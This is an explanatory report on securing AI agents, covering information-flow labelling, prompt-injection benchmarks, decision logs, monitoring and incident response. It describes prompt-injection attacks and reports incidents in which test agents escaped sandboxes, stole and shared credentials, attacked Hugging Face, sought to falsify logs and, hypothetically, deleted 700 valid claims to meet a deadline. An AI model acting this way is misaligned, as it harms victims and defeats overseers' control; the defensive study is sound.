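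The usual answer is endorsement, which means deliberately raising the integrity of a piece of data after an independent check. The shop could endorse a claim when the courier's record shows no delivery and the ledger shows no earlier refund. If the shop gets 150 missing-parcel claims a day, and the courier has no record of delivery for 50 of them, the agent can pay those 50 without relying on the customer's word alone.

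The other 100 are the disputed claims discussed earlier, where the courier recorded a normal delivery. With labels, the shop has to decide openly how to treat these claims, although the labels can't show which customers are honest. It could send the claims to staff, or write an exception that accepts an unverified claim up to £50.

### How CaMeL and FIDES apply labels to language models

A language model reads its input as one sequence of text, so any word of its output may depend on any word of its input. The rule for combining labels therefore marks everything the model writes after reading a single untrusted email as untrusted. An assistant asked to summarise a user's emails and send the summary to his manager could read the emails but would then be unable to send anything.

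In 2023 Simon Willison suggested splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model processes the untrusted text but has no tools and can only return values.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds on this idea. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program before receiving any untrusted data. When the program needs information from untrusted text, it sends the text to the quarantined model. Every value carries a record of its source and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy. These policies can express more than simple levels, but the protection depends on each policy being written correctly.

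FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planning model choose each step after seeing the result of the one before. When a result would lower the trust level of what the model has read so far, FIDES stores that result in a variable. The model sees the variable's name and can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

The planning model doesn't need to read the data in what Costa and colleagues call data-independent tasks, where the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data turn out to be. One example is forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant. But if the task is to complete everything due today on a to-do list, the tool calls depend on what is on the list. For tasks like this, the planning model can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of its answer. In the shop example, the quarantined model could read the complaint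 and return one of "never arrived", "damaged" and "other". These answers can't contain a hidden instruction, but they can still be false.

Both systems treat the user's request as trusted, which is sensible for an employee's assistant but wrong for the refund agent, whose user is the customer. Without changes, either system would label a fraudster's message as trusted. The shop has to treat its own standing instructions as the request and every customer message as untrusted data.

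Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office, chat, travel and banking tasks and plants attacks in the data their tools return. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With those policies enforced, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more when both ran on o1, a model trained to reason at length. Both models are now old. With the policy checks off, hiding data from the model reduced task completion by 6.3%, and every planner tested, including FIDES, was open to practical attacks. So the checks blocked the attacks, and hiding data in variables helped the agent complete more tasks while the checks were on.

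### Systems from 2026 and what their protection costs

Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, commits to a plan more fully than CaMeL does. The model writes the complete plan once, in a small language with only six kinds of step. A checker then works out the label of every value before any tool runs, and rejects the whole plan if any step breaks a rule. The model doesn't get a second try, because it could learn from repeated rejections how to get an unsafe plan through.

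SPA also keeps labels in memory. If a user asks on Monday for an invoice that contains a criminal's account number, and on Tuesday asks the agent to pay the invoice, the number is still labeled untrusted.

On AgentDojo, writing the plan in advance reduced successful attacks on SPA to four of 949 (0.4%), even without labels. Adding labels stopped those four but lowered the success rate on ordinary tasks from 53% to 29%. The checker rejected about 53% of the plans, mostly because they used untrusted data in a trusted action. This comparison somewhat understates the value of labels, because the attacks mainly try to give the agent new instructions, and a fixed plan already stops most of those. Labels would also stop an attack that puts a false account number in a real invoice, which a fixed plan would miss.

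PACE, from Li and colleagues, makes two checks when an agent is about to call a tool. The first traces whether protected or untrusted data could reach an unsafe effect through the call. The second compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request permits, including the resource, the arguments and the budget.

They also tested the checks separately, on 1,167 cases with one model. On the AgentDojo cases, tracing alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero, but task completion fell from 76.8% to 13.6%. The authority check alone also reduced attacks to zero, and task completion was 64.6%. This supports the view that agents mainly need better permissions, although the authority check also uses some provenance. AgentDojo counts only actions the user never asked for, so it doesn't cover a genuine customer's false claim for a refund.

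Li and colleagues tested a version of PACE in which the authority check can restore a call that tracing has blocked. This makes the system more usable but gives up the other version's mathematical proof that untrusted data can't reach the effect. They searched for new attacks on 30 cases and found none that worked, compared with 21 that worked on an undefended agent. With only 30 cases, that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11%.

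In work on databases, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (Summers, Mohammed and Wu, 2025) points out that an access rule covers which tables someone may read, while a data-flow policy can also cover how a query combines their rows. An analyst at the shop may be allowed to read the refunds table, but a report on average refunds by village would reveal a customer's purchases if no other customer lived in that village. A data-flow policy can drop any line of the report that draws on fewer than three people.

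To do this, the database needs to know which rows contributed to each line of the result. Database researchers write this as a formula, in which × means that rows were joined and + means that they were alternatives or parts of a total. If customer row a matched refund rows b₁ and b₂, the provenance of the total is

a × b₁ + a × b₂

Storing such formulas for every result would be slow. Summers and his colleagues instead rewrite the query so that it counts the contributors as it runs. On most of their test queries this added almost no time.

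Some of the same researchers have since applied the idea to agents in *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026), which treats everything an agent reads and does as rows in a database. In one test, a user asks the agent to reorder a shirt, and an email the agent opens during checkout contains an instruction to buy diet pills. Buying the pills looks normal by itself, but the policy requires the product number to come from the matching row of the user's order history, so the software blocks the purchase. It also gives the agent the reason and the place to find an acceptable product number, so the agent can finish the job, whereas SPA would have abandoned it.

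This gives good results on the benchmarks, but each kind of request needs its own policy. A language model wrote most of the policies from users' requests, and some mistranslations may remain although people checked them.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which is designed to stop a personal assistant from leaking the private records it holds about people. Earlier defences told the model to check for consent whenever someone asked for private information. The model had to judge whether anyone had asked, so people could get around the check by disguising the request. FlowSeal labels each record with its owner, and software outside the model checks every attempt to write or share something. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, it reduced leaks from one type of attack to zero, compared with 34.7% under an earlier defence. A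 language model still decides whether a proposed text reveals a protected record, but it doesn't see the conversation in which an attacker could try to persuade it. The study did not cover prompt injection.

| System | Tested by | Benchmark | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo | None, with suitable policies | 8% or 16% more than a basic planner |
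| SPA, without labels | Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo | 0.4% | 53% |
| SPA, with labels | Girrens and Wang | AgentDojo | 0% | 29% |
| No defence | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, three models | 48%, almost 100%, 100% | 63%, 76%, 74% |
| CaMeL | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, same models | 0.3%, 28%, 36% | 35%, 60%, 57% |
| PACE | Li and colleagues | AgentDojo, same models | 0%, 5%, 8% | 60%, 75%, 72% |
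| Environment Steering | Summers and colleagues | Four benchmarks | 0.2% to 14%, down from 30% to 74% | Up to 12.7% more |
| FlowSeal | Shim and colleagues | Three benchmarks | 0% to 3.3% of private items leaked | 72%, against 76% for the best rival |

These figures come from different models and attacks, so only rows from the same paper are comparable. Li and colleagues also report the most successful type of attack for each model rather than an average. They are rivals of CaMeL's builders, who might have set it up differently. In their tests on WASP, a set of web tasks, FIDES let through 40% of attacks on one model, compared with 19% with no defence. Checking labels seems unlikely to help an attacker, so their setup probably didn't suit FIDES, which is some reason for caution about their CaMeL figures too.

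### When everything becomes untrusted

When data are combined, the result can be labeled no more trustworthy than the least trusted input, unless someone endorses the data. Suppose an agent reads ten documents for a task, and each independently has a 10% chance of containing an outsider's text. The chance that at least one does is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and one is enough to make the result untrusted. If the agent saves that result and uses it in another task next week, the result of that task is untrusted too.

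Girrens and Wang think this drawback is inherent in strict integrity rules, because so much legitimate work consists of acting on what outsiders send. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, has to read their invoices. They suggest labelling each field of a document separately and setting a different requirement for each argument of a tool. The shop does the first when it trusts the courier's delivery status but not the notes beside it, and the second when it requires a trusted account number for a refund but accepts an untrusted reason. Someone has to make all these choices, though, and a wrong one either blocks legitimate work or lets an attack through.

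### Influence through reasoning

Data is easy to trace when software copies it, but much harder to trace when a model reads it and then writes something in its own words. PACE can detect a protected value after some standard re-encodings, but Li and colleagues say it can miss a value the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. A text may also affect which tool the agent chooses without any of its words appearing in the call.

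The strict approach treats everything the model writes as depending on everything it has read, which brings back the problem of spreading labels. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) instead try to measure how much each source influenced the output. Their system, NeuroTaint, analyzes an agent's log after the agent has finished, so it finds problems but doesn't block them. It looks for passages in a tool call that resemble an untrusted source in wording or meaning. If it finds none, it replaces the source with neutral text such as "No relevant information found" and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

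The researchers tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios. Untrusted data influenced a sensitive action in 200 of them. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES, used as a detector, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint's audit took about a quarter of a second per execution, and each question to the language model used 457 tokens on average.

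The comparison somewhat favors NeuroTaint, because FIDES is designed to block actions, which it can do without knowing whether a particular source had any effect. FIDES also raised no alarms in 4 of the 20 software frameworks, which looks more like a failed connection than a weakness of the method. Excluding those frameworks, FIDES found 108 of 160, still with 106 false alarms, so NeuroTaint remains well ahead. On two older benchmarks that measure unsafe actions rather than influence, the two systems were almost equal.

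NeuroTaint also relies on a model's opinion to answer "would the agent still have done it?" The auditing model could be wrong, and Cai and colleagues say its stated confidence is not a calibrated probability. Most of the cases NeuroTaint missed were ones where the agent had rephrased the source several times or stored it for later. It also raised false alarms when an answer was merely on the same subject as the untrusted source.

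### Gaps in the tracking

A proof of noninterference covers only the parts of a system that carry labels. Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL that show how easily this goes wrong. In the first, a program has to keep a bank balance secret, but does the following:

1. Set a = yes and b = yes.
2. If the balance is above £10,000, set a = no.
3. If a = yes, set b = no.
4. If b = yes, send an email.

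If the balance is high, step 2 changes a, and CaMeL marks a as secret. Step 3 then does nothing, so CaMeL leaves b marked as public. The email goes out and reveals that the balance is high. The secret affected b through an instruction that didn't run, so software that tracks only the instructions that do run can't detect the leak. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. Garby and colleagues' system stops the program at step 2, where a secret condition is about to change a public value.

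Stopping also leaks information, since an observer who sees the program stop can infer that the balance was high. Most guarantees allow one yes-or-no answer to leak per run. CaMeL's second gap is that the ordinary code around it, which doesn't track labels, restarts a program after a failure, so an attacker can get one answer after another. Finding an eight-digit account number takes 27 answers, because 2²⁷, about 134 million, exceeds the 100 million possible numbers.

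They also criticise FIDES for exceptions that are hard to audit. FIDES can let through a value that a policy would otherwise block if the value has only a few possible settings, such as yes or no, because it can carry so little information. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their tests. If a company switches it on, someone who later reads a log can't tell an intended exception from a leak.

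Garby and colleagues make every exception an explicit instruction called "endorse", which a reviewer can search for. They also prove that raising the integrity of data in this way leaves the secrecy guarantee intact. They checked their proofs with software called Lean, and the proofs cover the same program that runs the agent. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and switching those checks on halved CaMeL's completion rate. This is the best evidence so far that strict tracking need not reduce task completion so much, although it covers only one of the benchmark's four areas.

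A proof about the software does not cover what the people around it do. If a helpful clerk copies an account number from a customer's email into the order record, the system will treat the number as trusted, and the refund agent will pay into that account. The shop would need a separate rule for changes to order records, such as requiring a small test payment from the new account.

### Trusted data that are false

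A label shows where data came from, but even a reliable source can be wrong. When the parcel was left at the wrong house, the courier's signed delivery record was false, yet it would be labelled trusted and the customer's true complaint untrusted. A shop that always preferred trusted data would refuse him a refund, so it needs a way for customers to challenge a trusted record, for example by asking the driver for a photograph of the door.

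Models also make mistakes with data that are both trusted and true. Costa and colleagues point out that a model can misread what its user wants, or call a tool unnecessarily, even without untrusted data. Girrens and Wang do not intend SPA to prevent alignment failures. When the refund agent labelled 700 valid claims as duplicates to meet a deadline, it was working from the manager's instructions and the shop's own database. If the deletion tool accepted the agent's judgement because those sources were trusted, all 700 deletions would pass the label check.

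## Monitoring decisions and acting in time

Labels would not stop these deletions, so the shop also needs to notice them while it can still restore the claims. This requires a record of why the agent acted, a person or system to examine it, and the power to stop the agent.

### Access logs and decision records

Most organisations already keep an access log, a list of who called which tool, when, on which object, and whether the system allowed it. A refund might appear in the shop's log as

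9 June, 03:12:44; refund agent; pay refund; order 5521; allowed

The entry would look the same whether the courier had lost the parcel, the agent had misread the refund policy, or a sentence in the customer's message had determined the agent's decision.

A decision record links an action to the inputs, permissions and system version behind it. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine on the incidents of 2026 proposes five questions that a company should be able to answer from its records: who the agent is and who owns it, what it could do at that moment, why the software allowed the action, what the agent had read beforehand, and whether staff could stop it and reconstruct the sequence of events. A company can test itself by picking one important action from the past week and trying to answer these questions using only the records it already has.

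*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, distinguishes what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note in the agent's memory can cause a refund without justifying it. The record should therefore list everything the agent read and, separately, the facts that the shop's own checks confirmed.

Suppose the customer on order 5521 bought his £80 headphones on 4 May, and his card has since expired. The record of his refund could look like this:

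| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 9 June, 03:12:44 |
| Principal and person responsible | The shop; the refunds manager |
| System version | Model release 4.2, instructions version 31, payment tool version 8 |
| Request | Customer's message, "It never came" (untrusted) |
| Other inputs | Order record; courier's status "no delivery", read at 03:12:38; delivery notes (untrusted); refund policy version 11; no memory notes |
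| Permissions at that moment | This customer's orders only, up to £200, to an account in the order record |
| Checks | Amount within price: yes. No earlier refund: yes. Account number from order record: yes. Claim agrees with courier's status: yes |
| Agent's stated reason | "Courier shows no delivery. Policy allows a refund." |
| Action | Pay £80 to the account in the order record |
| Human approval | Not required up to £200 |
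| How to undo it | Cancel before the bank run at 09:00; after that, ask the customer |
| Outcome, added later | 11 June: courier finds the parcel in its depot |

In this example, the shop replaced version 11 of its policy with version 12 on 1 June. Version 12 requires the agent to have the courier search its depots before paying, but the agent's search tool kept returning version 11. A manager who compares the record with the list of current policies can spot the mistake without interpreting anything the model wrote. She can also look up the other missing-parcel claims that relied on version 11. At 150 such claims a day, that is 1,200 cases in eight days. With only an access log, she would have to start from all 80,000 decisions the agent made in that time.

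Ordinary software outside the model should write every field except the stated reason. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack showed interest in falsifying their records, so an agent can't be trusted to keep the evidence against itself. To reveal later changes, the software can also chain the records together:

cₙ = H(cₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

H calculates a short checksum, and each checksum depends on every record up to that point. If someone alters record 500, c₅₀₀ and all later checksums change. Every hour, the shop sends the latest checksum to a computer that the agent can't write to, so rewriting older records then produces a mismatch. The chain doesn't reveal records that the software never wrote. To find missing payment records, the shop can compare the number of payments on its bank statement with the number in its records.

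Wang and colleagues found few reports of agent systems with this kind of protection. They built their collection by following citations from fifteen starting works, so they may have missed some systems.

### Why an agent's explanation is not proof

A model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice, but its stated reasons are still useful evidence. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring of written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it is a better guide to a repeat of that attack than to a new one.

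An investigator can test an agent's explanation by running the case again. Suppose she gives the agent the saved inputs for order 5521 twenty times, then twenty more times with the courier's status changed to "delivered". If the agent pays 19 times in the first set and once in the second, the results support its explanation for this case. If it pays 19 times and then 18, the courier's status made little difference, whatever the agent wrote. She needs the exact inputs and the same version of the model, which the supplier may have withdrawn by the time anyone complains.

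### What NIST heard from practitioners

Organisations have little established practice to copy. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, NIST AI 800-4, March 2026) collects the difficulties that practitioners report. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, with over 200 participants from government, industry, universities and civil society.

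They divide monitoring into six categories:

- Functionality: whether the system still works as intended.
- Operations: whether it provides a consistent service across its infrastructure.
- Human factors: how people and the system interact, including whether they find it transparent.
- Security: where it is open to attack and misuse.
- Compliance: whether it follows laws, standards and guidelines.
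- Large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people to flourish.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that functionality and security problems overlap. When customers discover a wording that makes the refund agent pay false claims, the shop has both kinds of problem. If a separate team handles each kind, each team may leave it to the other.

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps (areas that researchers have neglected) from barriers (known obstacles). Detecting deceptive behaviour is the only barrier they list that is specific to security monitoring. A system that can tell when someone is monitoring it may behave well only at those times. NIST's *New Report*, a web page that summarises the findings, instead lists methods for detecting such behaviour as a gap.

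Another barrier is that the logs are split among companies. The shop has a record of the payment, the model's supplier may hold the text that led to it, and the courier has what the driver entered. To reconstruct what happened, someone needs a case number that all three use and clocks that agree. When many agents run on many computers, communication delays make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

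The third barrier is missing ground truth, the correct answers to compare the system's decisions with. These answers often arrive late or cost a lot to obtain, and in cases like the shop's disputed parcels they may never arrive.

Rao and colleagues report practitioners' opinions and don't measure how much harm each problem causes. The same problems turned up in several of the 2026 incidents, which is more impressive because the paper's literature review ends in June 2025.

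### Before, during or after the action

A monitor that checks a decision before it takes effect can block it, but the customer has to wait for the check. At 10,000 decisions a day, a two-second check uses about five and a half hours of computing time. If a second language model has to read everything the first one read, the shop's model bill could roughly double. The check needs only the data the agent already has, but if another company supplies the check, that company also sees the customers' messages.

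OpenAI has a system of this type, called auto-review, in its customer products, but had not used it in the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. When OpenAI later ran auto-review on some of the transcripts, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmless actions auto-review would also have delayed.

Other failures become visible only over a sequence of actions. Each of the agent's 700 deletions looked acceptable by itself, but a counter that stopped the agent after 20 deletions in an hour would have saved the other 680 claims. Such a monitor adds almost no delay because it can run alongside the agent, though the first few harmful actions will go through. The main burden is combining and storing logs. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent found 14 exposed user credentials and posted them on the message board for agents in other test runs,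 so a monitor that treated each run separately would have detected only part of the attack.

Hugging Face detected an intrusion through a combination of security signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company's software uses a language model to sort such signals from the daily noise.

The shop can also monitor decisions afterwards, using outcomes such as complaints, returned parcels and disputed payments. This doesn't delay anyone, and the shop already collects most of the data. Staff could also review a random sample. Reviewing 100 decisions at two minutes each takes three hours and twenty minutes, but if 50 of the day's 10,000 decisions are wrong, there is only a 39% chance that the sample contains any of them (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). Complaints help staff find honest claims that the agent refused, because those customers will probably write again, but someone who got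 £80 by lying will keep quiet.

Outcome monitoring requires keeping records the longest, so it poses the greatest privacy risk. According to research cited by Rao and colleagues, times and details of activity can identify a person even if the record has no name. The shop could delete customers' messages after 90 days and keep only the results of its checks, but then nobody could rerun an older case to test the agent's explanation.

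Workshop participants also told Rao and colleagues that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost, especially for agents that work on long tasks. A reasonable compromise is to match the amount of monitoring to what the agent can do. For example, according to Infosecurity Magazine, an agent that summarises public documents needs much less monitoring than one that moves money.

### How long discovery, containment and notification took

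Incident reports often give a single response time, which can hide where the delay was. Three intervals matter: from the first harm to its discovery, from discovery to containment, and from discovery to telling the people affected. Containment here means the harm has stopped, which may be later than the first attempt to stop it.

| Case | First known harm | Harm to discovery | Discovery to containment | Discovery to notification |
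|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's account recovery | 17 April | 44 days | Same day, according to Meta; about 2 days, according to users | 5 days to state authorities, 12 days to users by formal notice |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | No date given | No date given | 84 days, counted from the access itself |
| Hugging Face, seen by OpenAI | 11 July | 8 days to the alert, 9 to the link with Hugging Face | 1 day to the first measures, 10 days to the last shutdown | 1 day |
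| Hugging Face, seen by the victim | 11 July | 2 to 5 days | No date given | Public statement 5 days after the first harm |
| AISI's hacking test | 25 July | About 3 days | About 1 hour | Before AISI's report; no date given |

The start dates are uncertain. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), a formal letter to users, dates the flaw's effects from 17 April, but hackers had reportedly discussed it since March. OpenAI's agents first used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential on 13 May, two months before the break-in. For the Medicare portal, Infosecurity Magazine gives the dates of the access and the notification but not when OpenAI discovered the access. The 84 days could therefore reflect poor monitoring, slow reporting or both.

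The piece praises AISI for containing its incident within an hour. That hour began with the alert, when the agent had already been working for up to three days. The alert also had little to do with what made the agent's conduct harmful. AISI noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round some of GitHub's restrictions. If it had pressured the same volunteer over an ordinary connection, it might not have triggered the alert.

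OpenAI also discovered its part in the Hugging Face attack somewhat by accident. The alert of 19 July came from agents' activity inside OpenAI's systems, and that activity had not contributed to the attack. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had noticed the intruder days before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing, and had already replaced two of the same credentials after its own investigation. The two companies then matched further evidence.

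For the shop, the loss from a repeated fraud is

loss = r × (D + C)

where r is the loss per day, D the time from first harm to discovery, and C the time from discovery to containment. At £10,000 a day, with a discovery time as long as Meta's and a containment time as short as AISI's, the shop would lose £440,000 before discovery and about £400 afterwards. Halving the containment time would save £200, and halving the discovery time £220,000.

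Notification isn't in the formula, because it mainly limits other people's losses. An Instagram user who knows somebody got into his account can warn his friends about messages sent in his name. Pixel Envy's *Meta Says A.I.-assisted Account Hijackings Began in April* quotes a newsletter report that Meta first notified people with a password-reset message, while some users were still reporting new takeovers. Attackers had been requesting password resets for weeks, so some owners could easily have mistaken the message for another attack.

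### Warnings that nobody acted on

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight had installed new software on seven of its eight order-routing servers, but a technician had missed the eighth. When customers' orders reached that server, they triggered an old function that no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. In trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades.

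At 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error on the router, and it sent 97 emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The software reported the fault an hour and a half before any harm occurred, but no one had the job of reading the emails and stopping the router. Encryption and passwords would not have stopped the orders, because they all came from Knight's own authorised system.

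OpenAI had people reading its alerts, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

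On 5 July, after the agents overloaded the server that distributes software packages, OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. This time the company took the server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses it knew about. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and just after midnight on 8 July agents reached the internet again. The incident managers had not realised how significant the message board was.

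Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, because the agents later got out through a different flaw. But the delay may have done other harm. In July, agents rebuilt the message board. OpenAI had trained these agents while the original board and the unintended internet access were available, and they may have learned from that experience.

One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues who can act when monitoring finds something. OpenAI's new procedure is clearer about this than its old one. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff who are paged can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that stops a test when nobody answers.

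The important change is that a run should now stop unless someone can show that it is harmless. On 27 June the run continued because no one saw enough reason to stop it. Even under the new rule, an agent could still act for an hour if both half-hours ran out, and Knight lost its money in 45 minutes. When harm can build up that quickly, software has to stop the system before people investigate.

### Limits, holds and approval

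A daily limit on what the agent can pay out reduces losses from fraud even if nobody has noticed a problem. Suppose the agent normally pays £60,000 a day, and the shop sends every further claim to staff once the day's total reaches £75,000. On an average day, fraud can then add at most £15,000, compared with a theoretical maximum of almost £2 million without the limit. The limit slows the losses, but they could still reach £660,000 over 44 days, so the shop also needs to detect the fraud. An attacker could also use up the day's total deliberately and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

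A hold is a wait between a decision and its effect, during which the shop can cancel. With a hold of H days, the loss becomes

loss = r × (D + C − H), or zero if H is longer than D + C

If the shop discovers and stops the fraud within a day, a two-day hold prevents the entire loss. If it takes 44 days, the same hold saves only £20,000 of £440,000, and every honest customer has waited two days for their money. A hold is therefore worth little without fast monitoring. Holds make most sense for unusual cases, such as a refund to a new bank account.

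Meta could have put a hold on account recovery, writing to the old email address and waiting a day for an objection before it sent a reset link to a new one. Most of the victims presumably still had their old mailboxes and could have stopped the takeover. For a user who has lost his mailbox, an extra day is a small delay when recovery used to take weeks. The hold would not have protected a dormant account such as the Obama White House's, where a warning might have gone unread.

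Human approval can stop a decision if the approver sees more than the agent's summary. A clerk who sees only "courier shows no delivery, policy allows a refund" will approve the refund for order 5521 too. She also needs to see the policy version and the courier's record. The approval has to come through a channel that agents can't write to. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent had paused, then took another agent's "GO" as permission to continue.

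Approval worked when the volunteer rejected malicious code from AISI's agent, but AISI is adding monitoring that can flag or block actions while a test is running.

### What a company can undo

To undo a decision, a company first has to stop the agent completely. Infosecurity Magazine advises halting the program, revoking the agent's credentials and cancelling any queued actions. Otherwise, a refund agent switched off at 8:00 could still have 300 payments waiting for the 9:00 bank run.

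Then the company has to find out what the agent did. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and used AI agents to analyse it in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

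How much a company can then undo depends on the decision:

| Decision | What the company can undo | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Refund still on hold | The whole payment | A delay for an honest customer |
| Refund already paid to a bank account | The payment, if the customer returns it | The loss, if he doesn't |
| Refusal of a valid claim | The refusal, by paying later | A customer who has given up or thrown away his evidence |
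| Deletion of records | The deletion, from a backup | Anything added since the last backup |
| Password reset for an intruder | The loss of the account | Whatever he read or posted |
| Disclosure of private data | Passwords and keys in the data, by replacing them | Every copy that others have made |

Attempts to undo a problem can also go wrong. While its losses were growing, Knight removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. A company also has to find and disable whatever its agents have left behind. Earlier agents had left material in storage that could be used to create administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents in a different OpenAI test, running on a different model, found this material and used it to regain control of the package server.

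The shop can make more of its agent's decisions reversible by changing the agent's tools. If "delete" only hides a claim for 30 days, the manager can restore all 700 claims when the first customers complain. She can't take back a customer's address that the agent has sent to the wrong person. Meta was able to secure the stolen Instagram accounts, but according to The Decoder, the data open to the intruders included birth dates and direct messages. Securing an account doesn't undo the disclosure of anything an intruder has already read. Monitoring helps with this kind of disclosure only if it can block the decision before the system acts on it.

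## Anomaly detection and its error rates

To block a harmful decision in time, a monitor has to pick it out from thousands of harmless ones. One method is to look for unusual decisions. This method comes from intrusion detection, the automated search of computer records for signs of break-ins. The field was about 20 years old when Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out why its alarms are so often false.

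### Anomalies, broken rules and harmful decisions

An anomaly is a decision, or a group of decisions, that lies further than a chosen threshold from a baseline, the measured pattern of normal behaviour:

distance(x, baseline) > threshold

*Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) describes the simplest version for students. The baseline is an average, and the threshold is a number of standard deviations (a measure of how widely values scatter around their average). Suppose the shop pays out £60,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of £3,000. A threshold of three standard deviations raises an alert when the day's total goes above £69,000 or below £51,000. If the totals follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of ordinary days stay within those limits, so the shop gets roughly one false alert a year. With a threshold of two standard deviations, it would get about one every three weeks.

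*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) checks agents against two kinds of rules that people write in advance: obligations, which an agent should carry out, and prohibitions, which it must never violate. Its software records the system calls and network traffic of every process the agent starts. It does this from outside the agent, because the agent's own record may leave some of this activity out.

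A harmful decision, for the shop, is one it would not have endorsed had it known the facts. Each of the three can occur without the others:

| Refund | Anomaly? | Broken rule? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £195 to a week-old account, for a parcel that really did contain a brick | Yes | No | No |
| £15 for a parcel the courier really lost, paid without the depot search that the current policy requires | No | Yes | No |
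| £80 for headphones that the customer has at home | No | No | Yes |

An anomaly is therefore only a reason to look at a decision, and somebody still has to find out whether it did any harm.

### Inputs, decisions and sequences

The shop can take a baseline of what goes into the agent, what it decides, and the order in which it acts.

A change over time in the inputs is a form of drift. Banks often measure it with the population stability index (PSI), for example to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the ones they used to build a credit score. They sort the cases into bands and compare each band's share of the total now (a) with its share in the baseline (e):

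PSI = sum over all bands of (a − e) × ln(a / e)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the value of the goods in each refund claim, the shop might find:

| Value of claim | Baseline share | Share this week | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to £20 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| £20 to £50 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| £50 to £100 | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| £100 to £200 | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.071 |

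By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. Here the index is below 0.1, although the number of the most expensive claims has doubled from 500 to 1,000 a day. A fraud campaign of 50 false claims a day at £200 each would raise the index by only about 0.0005. The index is useful for detecting when the agent's customers differ from the ones its developers tested it on, but it is poor at detecting fraud.

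Measuring decisions can be much more sensitive if the shop looks at the right ones. Suppose the agent normally pays 20 refunds a day in the range £190 to £200. If these are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5 (the square root of 20). The same 50 false claims would raise the count to 70, or 11 standard deviations above normal. But somebody has to think of counting refunds in that range. If the shop instead monitors 1,000 counts, each with a threshold of three standard deviations, it can expect about three false alerts a day.

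The sequence of an agent's steps shows how it reached a decision. To handle a normal refund, the agent might read the message, read the order, check the courier's record and pay. Software can store a baseline of every 3-gram, or run of three consecutive steps, that occurs in normal work, and raise an alert when a new one appears. If the agent pays without checking the courier's record, it produces the 3-gram "read message, read order, pay", which is not in the baseline, so the software raises an alert.

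A model that learns short sequences will accept some nonsense. In Beznosov's example, a model that learns pairs of words from "how is it going?" and "the sky is blue" will accept "how is blue", because it has seen both "how is" and "is blue". Longer sequences fix this, but more legitimate sequences will then be new to the model, which will reject them.

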